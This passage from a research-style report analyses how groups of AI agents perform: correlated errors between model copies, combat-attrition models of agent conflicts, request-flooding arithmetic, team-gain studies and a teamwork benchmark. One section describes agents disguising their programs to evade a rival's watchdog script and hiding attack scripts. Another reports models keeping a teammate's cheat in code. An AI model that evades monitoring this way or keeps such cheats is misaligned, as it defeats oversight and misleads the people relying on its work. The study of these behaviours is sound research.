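| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation r stays the same as the group grows, the effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/r, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds almost nothing to reliability.

A hundred correlated agents still differ from three independent ones in some respects. They steal ten coins on average, while three would steal 0.3. The difference is also large when one success is enough, as when only one agent needs to find a way into a network. If each agent has a 10% chance, a hundred independent agents would almost certainly succeed at least once. Under the shared-failure model with r = 0.3, their chance is 73%, compared with 27% for three independent agents. The effective number describes how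 much a group's average result varies, so it suits votes and forecasts but is misleading for searches.

#### Why copies agree without talking

Copies of one model can get the same questions wrong without communicating, because those questions are hard for all of them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between separate samples from one model to differences in difficulty between questions. A vote among very many copies therefore gets a question right whenever the correct answer is the one the model gives most often.

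Two models can both score 60% when tested alone but differ in how much they gain from voting with copies of themselves. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, a majority vote among enough copies would score nearly 100%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and fails the rest, adding copies would not improve its score. To tell the two models apart, one would have to run each question several times and look at which answers change.

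*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured this similarity in teams of up to 30 agents. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B agreed almost completely before seeing each other's answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). On arithmetic problems with open-ended answers, initial agreement was 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after the agents read each other's answers and revised their own. Thirty agents that debated the arithmetic problems had an effective number of about 1.8, compared with about 6 when each agent reconsidered only its own answer.

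Those effective numbers measure how varied the answers are, so they are also low when a team agrees on the right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore separately measured whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions. They found a ceiling on this measure too, in every condition on the arithmetic problems, with or without debate. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different developers avoided the ceiling. Most of their models were small models that anyone can download, so the exact figures may not apply to today's strongest models.

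Anthropic has seen larger models behave alike in more open-ended work. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a computer game together at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of work on the code. When agents in another group each had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which translates programs, including its own code, into a form a computer can run. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

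The tendency that produced 18 identical branch names can do damage when agents share a resource. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they all cooperate, the agents all betrayed at the same time and lowered their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. None of these experiments gives a value of r for the coin game, because choosing the same project is different from failing together.

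#### Whether different models help

Mixing models from different companies may be only a partial remedy. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on which software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their votes had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. That figure probably understates their independence, because models also vote alike when they are all right.

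This difficulty does not arise with forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The correlation was just as high without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

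Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using results for more than 350 models. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

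Models from the same company were more alike, but so were accurate models from different companies. The regression for Helm implies that two average models from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74%. Single-agent scores therefore carry some information about groups. The models with the best scores have the most overlap in their errors, so mixing them brings less variety than mixing weaker models.

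Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings were independent, the share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Five or six independent employers would leave out as many applicants as these 20 did. Some of that agreement may be justified, because every competent employer would presumably reject the few applicants who suit the job badly.

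This weakens the claim that large numbers are the steady option. A hundred copies of a cheap model may give very steady results on ordinary days and then all fail on the same day. A small group of strong agents has the same problem if its members are copies of one model or different models with similar errors. But the correlations above come from questions, votes and forecasts. These experiments don't measure whether attacks and thefts by copies of one model fail together as often.

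### Effectiveness that changes during the fight

In the basic equations, each unit's effectiveness stays constant. Since the 1970s, military analysts have also used versions in which it changes over time to allow for factors such as weather, fatigue and supplies. Those versions are of limited help when an agent changes its behaviour in response to what its opponent has just done.

In the conflict between the three agents, one agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's program, so that the rival's watchdog script would leave it alone. Another gave its attack script a random, harmless-looking name so that the others would not find and stop it. If such a disguise works, the rival's effectiveness drops to almost nothing while all its agents are still running. If the rival later discovers the disguise, its effectiveness could recover just as quickly, and agents with a shared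 memory could pass the discovery on to every copy.

Even under the square law, the timing of such a discovery matters a great deal. When 100 strong units start a battle against 200 weak ones, the strong side would need to double its effectiveness to force a draw. After half an hour, when 47 strong units face 156 weak ones, it would need about 5.5 times its original effectiveness. An agent that learns quickly is therefore worth more than one that reaches the same level late, but a score on a fixed set of tasks with no opponent won't distinguish the two.

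Effectiveness also depends on the opponent. Some contests between programs are intransitive, as in the programming game Core War, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. A model that gives each program a single effectiveness figure cannot reproduce that pattern.

### Luck and sudden endings

The original equations leave out chance, so "the winner always wins", as Liang and Zhong (2025) put it in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*. They added random fluctuations to the square law and calculated the probability of each outcome. In their main example, 60 attackers face 20 defenders who are each nine times as effective, so the two sides are equally strong. The original equations predict exactly 33 attackers and 11 defenders after a certain time. With chance included, those numbers are among the most likely, but many others are possible,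 and a weaker side always has some chance of winning.

Liang and Zhong still assume that soldiers fall independently and never return, but their formula doesn't quite fit the first assumption. If soldiers fall independently, the variance of the number of losses in a short time should be about equal to the expected number. Liang and Zhong's variance is larger by a factor equal to the number of soldiers who could fall. This would explain why the attacker's chance of winning in their model doesn't depend on the size of the armies, whereas independent luck should average out in large ones. Losses in their model vary more as if soldiers fell in clumps, which may, by accident, suit copies of one AI model better than it suits soldiers.

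Some digital contests end with a single event, and random fluctuations around a smooth curve don't capture that kind of luck. CNA (2024), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes a model of cyber combat in which an intruder loses as soon as the defender detects it. The longer an intruder stays, the more likely it is to have been caught, even if it is highly skilled. An intruder may therefore do better to finish what it can quickly and leave.

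In such a contest, adding agents can make a side weaker, whereas in Lanchester's equations an extra unit never harms its own side. Suppose that an intruder has a 2% chance of being noticed in any hour, which gives a 38% chance over a day. If ten intruders enter and the discovery of any one exposes them all, the chance over a day rises to over 99%, assuming that each is detected independently of the others. A single skilled agent may therefore be the better choice, unless ten agents can finish the job in a tenth of the time.

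Defences can create thresholds too. The naval analyst Wayne Hughes published the salvo model in 1995 to describe missile battles between ships. Each side can intercept a certain number of missiles, and only the rest do damage. If the defenders can intercept 15 missiles, seven ships firing two each do no damage, while ten such ships get five missiles through. Automated filters with limited capacity might behave similarly. An extra agent could then make no difference or a large one, depending on how close the attack is to the filters' limit.

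Starting values are even less informative with more than two sides. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, show that the constant quantity that predicts the winner of a two-sided battle doesn't generally exist for three or more armies. It does exist in some special cases. Under unaimed fire, if everyone fights everyone, the army with the largest product of effectiveness and numbers wins. But if several armies join forces against one, the lone army has to divide its effort, and against two opponents it needs more than twice their combined strength to survive. The outcome can therefore change with the alliances even if the armies stay the same, and tests of each army on its own would not reveal which alliances will form.

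### Contests of request volume

An attrition model is most defensible when many small, similar actions add up. The clearest digital example is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a server so many requests that it can't answer its real users. Agents that flood a shared job queue can have the same effect, even if nobody intends harm.

Kılıç (2018), in *Effects of a DDoS Attack on a Military Operation*, added such attacks to the combination of attrition and epidemic equations and simulated how they would affect casualties. The simulation is about soldiers whose computers are under attack. For the contest over the server itself, a much simpler calculation will do. Suppose that a server can answer K requests a second and picks them at random. Real users send L requests, and A agents send a requests each. Once the total exceeds the server's capacity, the share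 of real requests that get an answer is:

K / (L + aA)

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 500 from real users. If 100 agents each send 45 requests a second, 20% of the real requests succeed. With 200 agents, about 11% succeed. Doubling each agent's request rate instead would have the same effect, so the number of agents and each agent's effectiveness are interchangeable, as under the linear law. We could learn almost everything we need from a test of one agent, because we can multiply its request rate by the number of agents.

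This calculation works as long as the defender can't tell the agents from real users. If the agents are copies that send similar requests, one filter rule may block them all, and the calculation then fails for the same reason as the square law.

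## Experiments that add agents to a shared task

Agents working on a shared-goal task have no opponent, so researchers can measure the effect of adding agents directly, as the team gain. If single-agent evaluations predicted the team gain well, a model's solo score would be enough to estimate whether adding agents would help, and roughly how much.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared the errors of more than 350 models.) They later revised the paper, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The figures below come from the revised preprint. Every run used the same prompts and tools, and only the model and the arrangement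 of the agents changed:

| Arrangement | How it works | Average success | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds and agree on an answer | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralized | A coordinator hands out work to three agents, checks it and combines it | 46.3% | 27.7 |
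| Hybrid | As centralized, but the three agents can also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest from each company. All nine were tested on four of the benchmarks and eight were tested on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

On average, three agents that talk to each other do about as well as one agent and need roughly four to six times as many turns. The independent arrangement does worst, but it takes no vote, so this result says little about majority voting. The averages also hide very large differences between tasks:

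| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
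| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% is a rise of 28 percentage points and −70.0% is a fall of 40.

Kim and colleagues examined the agents' records to see why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. In financial analysis, three agents could divide up the research, with one studying news and regulation, another company filings and the third operations.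 A single agent had to do all this in sequence and searched less widely.

You can't tell from a solo score whether a task divides up like this. Single agents scored about the same on Finance Agent (34.9%) and Terminal-Bench (34.4%), but the best team beat them by 28 points on Finance Agent and by less than one point on Terminal-Bench.

A model's score on the capability index doesn't fully determine how much it gains from working in a team either. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. All three score 75 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index that the study used. Alone they solved 45%, 36% and 34% of the tasks, and their best teams solved 48%, 50% and 48%, which are gains of 3, 14 and 14 percentage points. With perhaps a hundred tasks per run, luck could account for part of the difference between these gains,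 though probably not all of it.

### An equation for choosing an arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 coefficients to the 260 configurations. Its inputs include the model's index score, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of how the agents communicated. To test the regression, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth. The cross-validated R-squared was 0.373, so the regression accounts for a little over a third of the variation in results it was not fitted to.

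A simpler regression, with only the index score, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R-squared of 0.360. The other 16 coefficients therefore add almost nothing, given that R-squared varied by about 0.17 between the held-out fifths. Replacing the index with each model's average solo success on the six benchmarks helped more, raising R-squared to 0.413. The two capability measures correlated at only 0.45, so a general index is a fairly weak guide even to how well a single agent does this kind of work.

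Both R-squared figures concern the score of a configuration, so they don't say how well anyone could predict the team gain.

The equation picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 54% using capability alone and 20% expected from random guessing. But the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks as the rest of the data. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted success rates on it poorly. For the three newer models, it always chose the hybrid arrangement, which was never the best. It predicted 56% for hybrid teams that scored between 39% and 44%.

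### Where the 45% rule comes from

The best-known result of the study is a rule of thumb: adding agents stops paying once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule would let a buyer decide from a solo test alone, as long as the test uses the buyer's own task. It comes from two terms of the regression:

0.040 × N − 0.236 × P × N

N is the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and P is the single agent's success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their average. Raising N by one changes the predicted score by 0.040 − 0.236P. Adding agents therefore raises the predicted score when P is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, and lowers it when P is above that. Kim and colleagues convert this break-even point to a solo success rate of about 45%.

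The 45% break-even point is a rough estimate. It should be above the average single-agent success rate, which was 46.6%. The coefficient 0.040 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exactly right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If solo success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that range is about 40% to 60%.

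A more serious problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. If Minecraft crafting happens to suit single agents, all 45 configurations on that benchmark will show it, and they shouldn't count as 45 separate pieces of evidence. A cluster-robust correction allows for this by treating each benchmark as one group. It raises the p-value of the −0.236 term from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none.)

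Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the rule their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's success rate still has a p-value of 0.004 after the correction. But that term's coefficient is positive, which means that teams score higher on tasks where single agents score higher. This is unsurprising and doesn't show that the gain shrinks. Another term that remains significant after the correction supports the rule better, because it shows that arrangements in which errors spread more do relatively worse where the single agent's score is high (p = 0.030).

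The rule also correctly predicted whether a team would do better or worse than a single agent in 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. GPT-5-nano solved 5% of the software problems alone and 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 70% to 55%. These runs are part of the regression's data, so they don't test the rule independently. Each score also comes from only 20 tasks, and the team's score is the best of four arrangements, chosen after the results were in. With so few tasks, the best of four arrangements that are only as good as a single agent could easily score ten points higher by luck. Because this selection favors teams, the gains below 45% are weaker evidence than the losses above it.

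### Why a gain falls with its own baseline

Luck can also produce a rule like this when team size makes no difference. In an invented example, four models do exactly as well in a team as alone. Two have a true success rate of 40% and two have 60%. The solo test is short, so luck moves each score by ten points. For simplicity, luck doesn't affect the team scores.

| Model | True success rate | Solo test | Team test | Measured gain | Solo test, repeated |
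|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 40% | +10 | 30% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 40% | −10 | 50% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 60% | +10 | 70% |
| D | 60% | 70% | 60% | −10 | 50% |

The true gain is zero for all four models, but the best-fit line through the measured gains falls by half a point for every point on the original solo test and crosses zero at 50%. A researcher might wrongly conclude that teams help models below 50% and hurt models above it. The line slopes down because the gain is the team score minus the solo score, so bad luck on the solo test both lowers the baseline and raises the measured gain.

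Repeating the solo test removes the problem, because the chance error in the repeated scores is unrelated to the chance error in the gains. When we plot the gains against the repeated scores, the best-fit line is flat.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove the general formula. If the true slope is β, the measured slope tends towards:

λβ − (1 − λ)

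Here λ is the share of the variance in measured solo scores that reflects real differences between models. In the example, β is 0 and λ is one half, which gives −0.5. Longer tests bring λ closer to 1. If true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and are mostly near 50%, a 100-task test produces a false slope of about −0.06, while a 20-task test produces −0.24.

The regression behind the 45% rule predicts scores rather than gains, but it probably has a mild version of the same fault. Its data include the single-agent runs, where the score and the baseline are presumably the same number and so share the same luck. Team runs have different luck, so the baseline predicts their scores less well, which makes the −0.236 coefficient more negative. Four of the six benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks per run, which limits the role of luck, so the fault is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

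Models that score highly alone also have less room to gain from a team. A model that scores 95% alone can gain at most five percentage points, but it can lose up to 95.

### A test with customers in the loop

In all six benchmarks above, the agents get a task and nobody interrupts them. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, where the customer provides information bit by bit and may ask for things that company policy forbids. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays airline, retail and telecom customers. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to operate a device.

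The team was a three-agent version of the centralized arrangement. A coordinator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The preregistered study compared this team with a single agent of the same model, across six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations.

The teams did badly. Across the 12 combinations of model and customer type in the main analysis, the average team gain was −28 points, with a 95% interval from −44 to −12. A selection shows how much the results varied:

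| Model and customers | One agent | Team | Team gain (points) | Prediction of the 45% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | Gain |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | Gain |
| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 | Too close to call |
| GPT-5-mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 | Loss |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retail | 77.3% | 41.3% | −36.0 | Loss |
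| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 | Loss |

The rule predicted the direction correctly in 10 of the 12 clear cases. All ten were above 45%, where it predicts a loss, and it was wrong in both cases below 45%. Always predicting that the single agent would do better would have been correct in all 12.

Two rows have the same solo score, 77.3%, but their losses differ by a factor of three. A model's score with one kind of customer was also a poor predictor of its score with another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 78% with airline and retail customers, more than twice its telecom score.

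To avoid the problem with baselines, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its solo score with the other two kinds of customers. The slope of the gain from teamwork against capability was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68. The study can't resolve whether stronger models lose more from teamwork, because the gain might fall steeply as capability rises, stay level or increase. The scatter around the line was also far larger than chance variation in the tasks could explain.

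About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team used up its computing budget. Some of the rest may be due to a flaw in the team's design. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that didn't exist. Yang and Shi had required in advance that at least 90% of the coordinator's orders to change a record be carried out exactly as issued, but only about 25% were. Showing the coordinator the tool descriptions raised this to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix.

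They also built a single agent that planned and reviewed each step as the team did, under the same budget. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and telecom customers, it solved 36% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. Since planning and reviewing did not hurt this agent, the team's lower score came from either the division of the work or the missing tool descriptions, which this agent could see.

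The result also depends on which model simulates the customers. The GPT-5-nano team gained 2.7 points when a newer model played the airline customers and 10 points when an older one did, which was the only clear gain in the study.

This is good evidence that the 45% rule doesn't transfer automatically to a new kind of work. It is much weaker evidence that teams are bad at customer service, because Yang and Shi tested only one team arrangement, which had a known defect, and only two combinations were clearly below the threshold. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, used the best of four arrangements when they checked the rule on 16 pairs of model and benchmark.

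### What compute-matching changes

Compute-matching separates the effect of cooperation from the effect of extra computation, but researchers have to decide what to match.

The usual unit is the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. In a pilot run, Yang and Shi found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Each member of a team has to read its own instructions and much of the same conversation, so matching total tokens would mostly penalise the team for duplicate reading. Yang and Shi therefore counted only written tokens, including the model's hidden reasoning. They set the team's limit at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used, and no single agent reached it.

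The size of the limit changes the result considerably. These are the team gains for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with telecom customers:

| Limit on written tokens | Team gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Same as a fairly long single-agent conversation | −27.3 |
| Four times as much | −22.0 |
| None | +0.7 |

With the tightest limit, 98% of the team's conversations ran out of tokens. Without a limit, the team matched the single agent's success rate but wrote 5.5 times as much, so a company that pays by the token would choose the single agent. More tokens didn't help everywhere, since the GPT-5-nano team still lost 10 points with telecom customers when it had no limit.

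Kim and colleagues matched computation more loosely. They report that every arrangement averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often, and that single agents had about three times as many successes per token. The teams must then have used about three times as many tokens in total, so the matching presumably didn't count some of them. Strict matching would probably make their teams look worse.

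Tran and Kiela (2026) ran another matched comparison, using questions that take several steps of reasoning. According to Yang and Shi's summary, they gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, and the single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Tran and Kiela also argue that a single agent that makes perfect use of everything it has read is at least as efficient as any team, because agents in a team lose information when they compress what they know into messages. Real models don't make perfect use of long texts, so a team could still have an advantage when there is a lot to read.

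### Weaker agents against a stronger one

The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench in Kim and colleagues' study also allow a direct comparison between a team of weaker agents and one stronger agent:

| Weaker model | Best team, software repair | Best team, command-line jobs | Stronger model | Alone, software repair | Alone, command-line jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 35% | 30% | GPT-5 | 65% | 30% |
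| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 45% | GPT-5 | 65% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 20% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 45% |

The stronger agent won four of the six comparisons, even though the weaker team had a choice of four arrangements. The only weaker team to win was GPT-5-mini on command-line jobs, by three tasks out of 20. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

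How well teams of different models performed depended on how the agents were organized. On BrowseComp-Plus, three GPT-5 agents that debated solved 50% of the tasks, and one GPT-5 agent debating with two GPT-5-nano agents solved 51%. When a coordinator directed the other agents, mixing the models lowered the score. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5 agents solved 34% of the tasks, compared with 19% for a GPT-5 coordinator with GPT-5-nano workers and 21% for a GPT-5-nano coordinator with GPT-5 workers.

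Larger teams might still make up for weaker members, but communication becomes expensive. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of turns a team of n agents needs:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent needs about seven. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team has little left for its own work. However, the formula is an extrapolation from small teams, and in the same paper Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents before it declined.

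### Larger swarms

Anthropic has tried much larger groups on two tasks, one easy to divide among agents and one hard to divide. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and received the same instructions. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents and assigned each one a part of the code to search.

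With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the swarm and three for the independent agents. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Much of the swarm's lead therefore came from searching outside the core code, which independent agents could also have been allowed to do.

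The two searches found only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But those 12 are more than half of the flaws the independent agents found, so the swarm would have been a fair substitute for them. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated search in the future. The experiment can't measure team gain as defined here, because no single agent had the whole budget.

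A swarm running the model Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. On this task, the choice of model mattered more than whether the agents worked as a swarm or independently, at least within the core code.

The harder task was to build a fantasy game that runs in a web browser. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked on it for 12 hours. Here the agents depended on each other's code, and one agent's change could break another's. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, proposals that take effect only when someone merges them into the shared program.

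The five models differed in how they worked together:

| Model | Merging | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Merged few of their pull requests, and fewer as the group grew | Worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Merged most of them | Mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Merged most of them | Often worked on files that other agents had written |

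With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, most of which remained unfinished. Assigning roles or appointing one agent chief executive made little difference.

All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, and their controls were hard to understand. Better merging therefore did not lead to a better product. The experiment also doesn't show that Sonnet 5's habit of sharing files is an advantage, since keeping to separate files can be a sensible way to divide a program. The smallest group had ten agents, so it is unclear whether one agent would have built a better game.

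A smaller experiment by Anthropic shows more clearly that solo scores can fail to predict how groups perform. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were spread among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it used. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in 17% to 36%. The solo scores were too similar to predict which groups would share what they knew. A more capable model doesn't necessarily share more. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, although both had instructions to maximise the group's revenue.

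## Experiments on how well individual models work in a team

A group can fail because its members work badly together, even if each of them could have done the job alone. Psychologists disagree about how much this matters for people, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in AI models.

### The dispute about human groups

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first study a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. IQ tests show a similar pattern in individuals. But the group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence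 of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26).

In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and got a very different result. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups (a correlation of about 0.9). In a statistical model that tries to remove measurement error, IQ explained the group factor completely. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that a general group factor exists, because the proposed factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks.

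Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), with Woolley among them, then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again and concluded that how a group collaborates matters more than its members' skill. Their dataset is much larger than Bates and Gupta's, but the dispute isn't settled, and its answer might not apply to AI. A comparison of weak and strong models probably covers a wider range of ability than a study of adult volunteers, so range restriction could hide a link between individual skill and group performance in people even if that link is obvious in models.

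### A teammate who causes trouble

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which uses a method from psychology. In some classic experiments, an actor plays a member of the group and behaves the same way with every participant, so differences in the result come from the participant. In the benchmark, the participant is an AI model and the actor is a scripted teammate.

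The benchmark has 240 tasks, which Wu and colleagues built from accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems, recorded negotiations and other sources. Each task has three versions:

- The model works alone and has all the facts.
- The model works in a team of two to five, and the scripted teammate behaves well.
- The scripted teammate causes a problem, and the model has to deal with it.

The scripted teammate chooses from fixed lines, depending on how other language models classify the last message it received. The remaining teammates are ordinary models, and a program checks the outcome. The tasks cover eight dimensions of teamwork, with 30 tasks each. The table gives average scores for the five flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download:

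| Dimension | What goes wrong | Flagship models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100% | 78% |
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 96% | 75% |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that a fact is decisive | 88% | 30% |
| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 83% | 53% |
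| Taking over | A weaker model has cheated or left a false record | 81% | 45% |
| Taking initiative | Something important is nobody's job | 73% | 16% |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 45% | 9% |
| Handling conflict | A teammate insists on a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16% | 25% |

Wu and colleagues tested 18 models at the lightest reasoning setting each provider offers. Overall scores ranged from 19.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 76.6 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Every model scored lower with the difficult teammate than with the well-behaved one, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. Five of the six models tested at a higher reasoning setting improved, by at most 5.7 points.

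The initiative tasks show that a model can fail in a team at a task it can do alone. In one, the model is a buyer for a university, and a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, while Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and moved only its own orders. In another task, a patient with a latex allergy was in the wrong place on a colleague's surgery list. Opus caught the problem and Astra never opened the list, though both models could do both tasks alone.

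The flagship models had already recognised the problem in 62% of the tests they failed. They failed 56 of the coding tasks that they took over from a model that had cheated. In 44 of those failures, they left the cheat in the final code, often after pointing it out themselves.

### Capability and teamwork scores

The teamwork score rises steeply with general capability. For the 17 models with a score on the Artificial Analysis index, the correlation is 0.92 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.97), so the index accounts for about 85% of the variation. Without the two weakest models, the correlation is still 0.89. Ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chat answers, correlate less strongly with the teamwork score (0.76).

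That is strong support for the view that capability carries over to work with others. It is much less useful for choosing among the best models:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Teamwork score | Tasks solved alone, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 71.0 | 227 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 186 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 76.5 | 238 |
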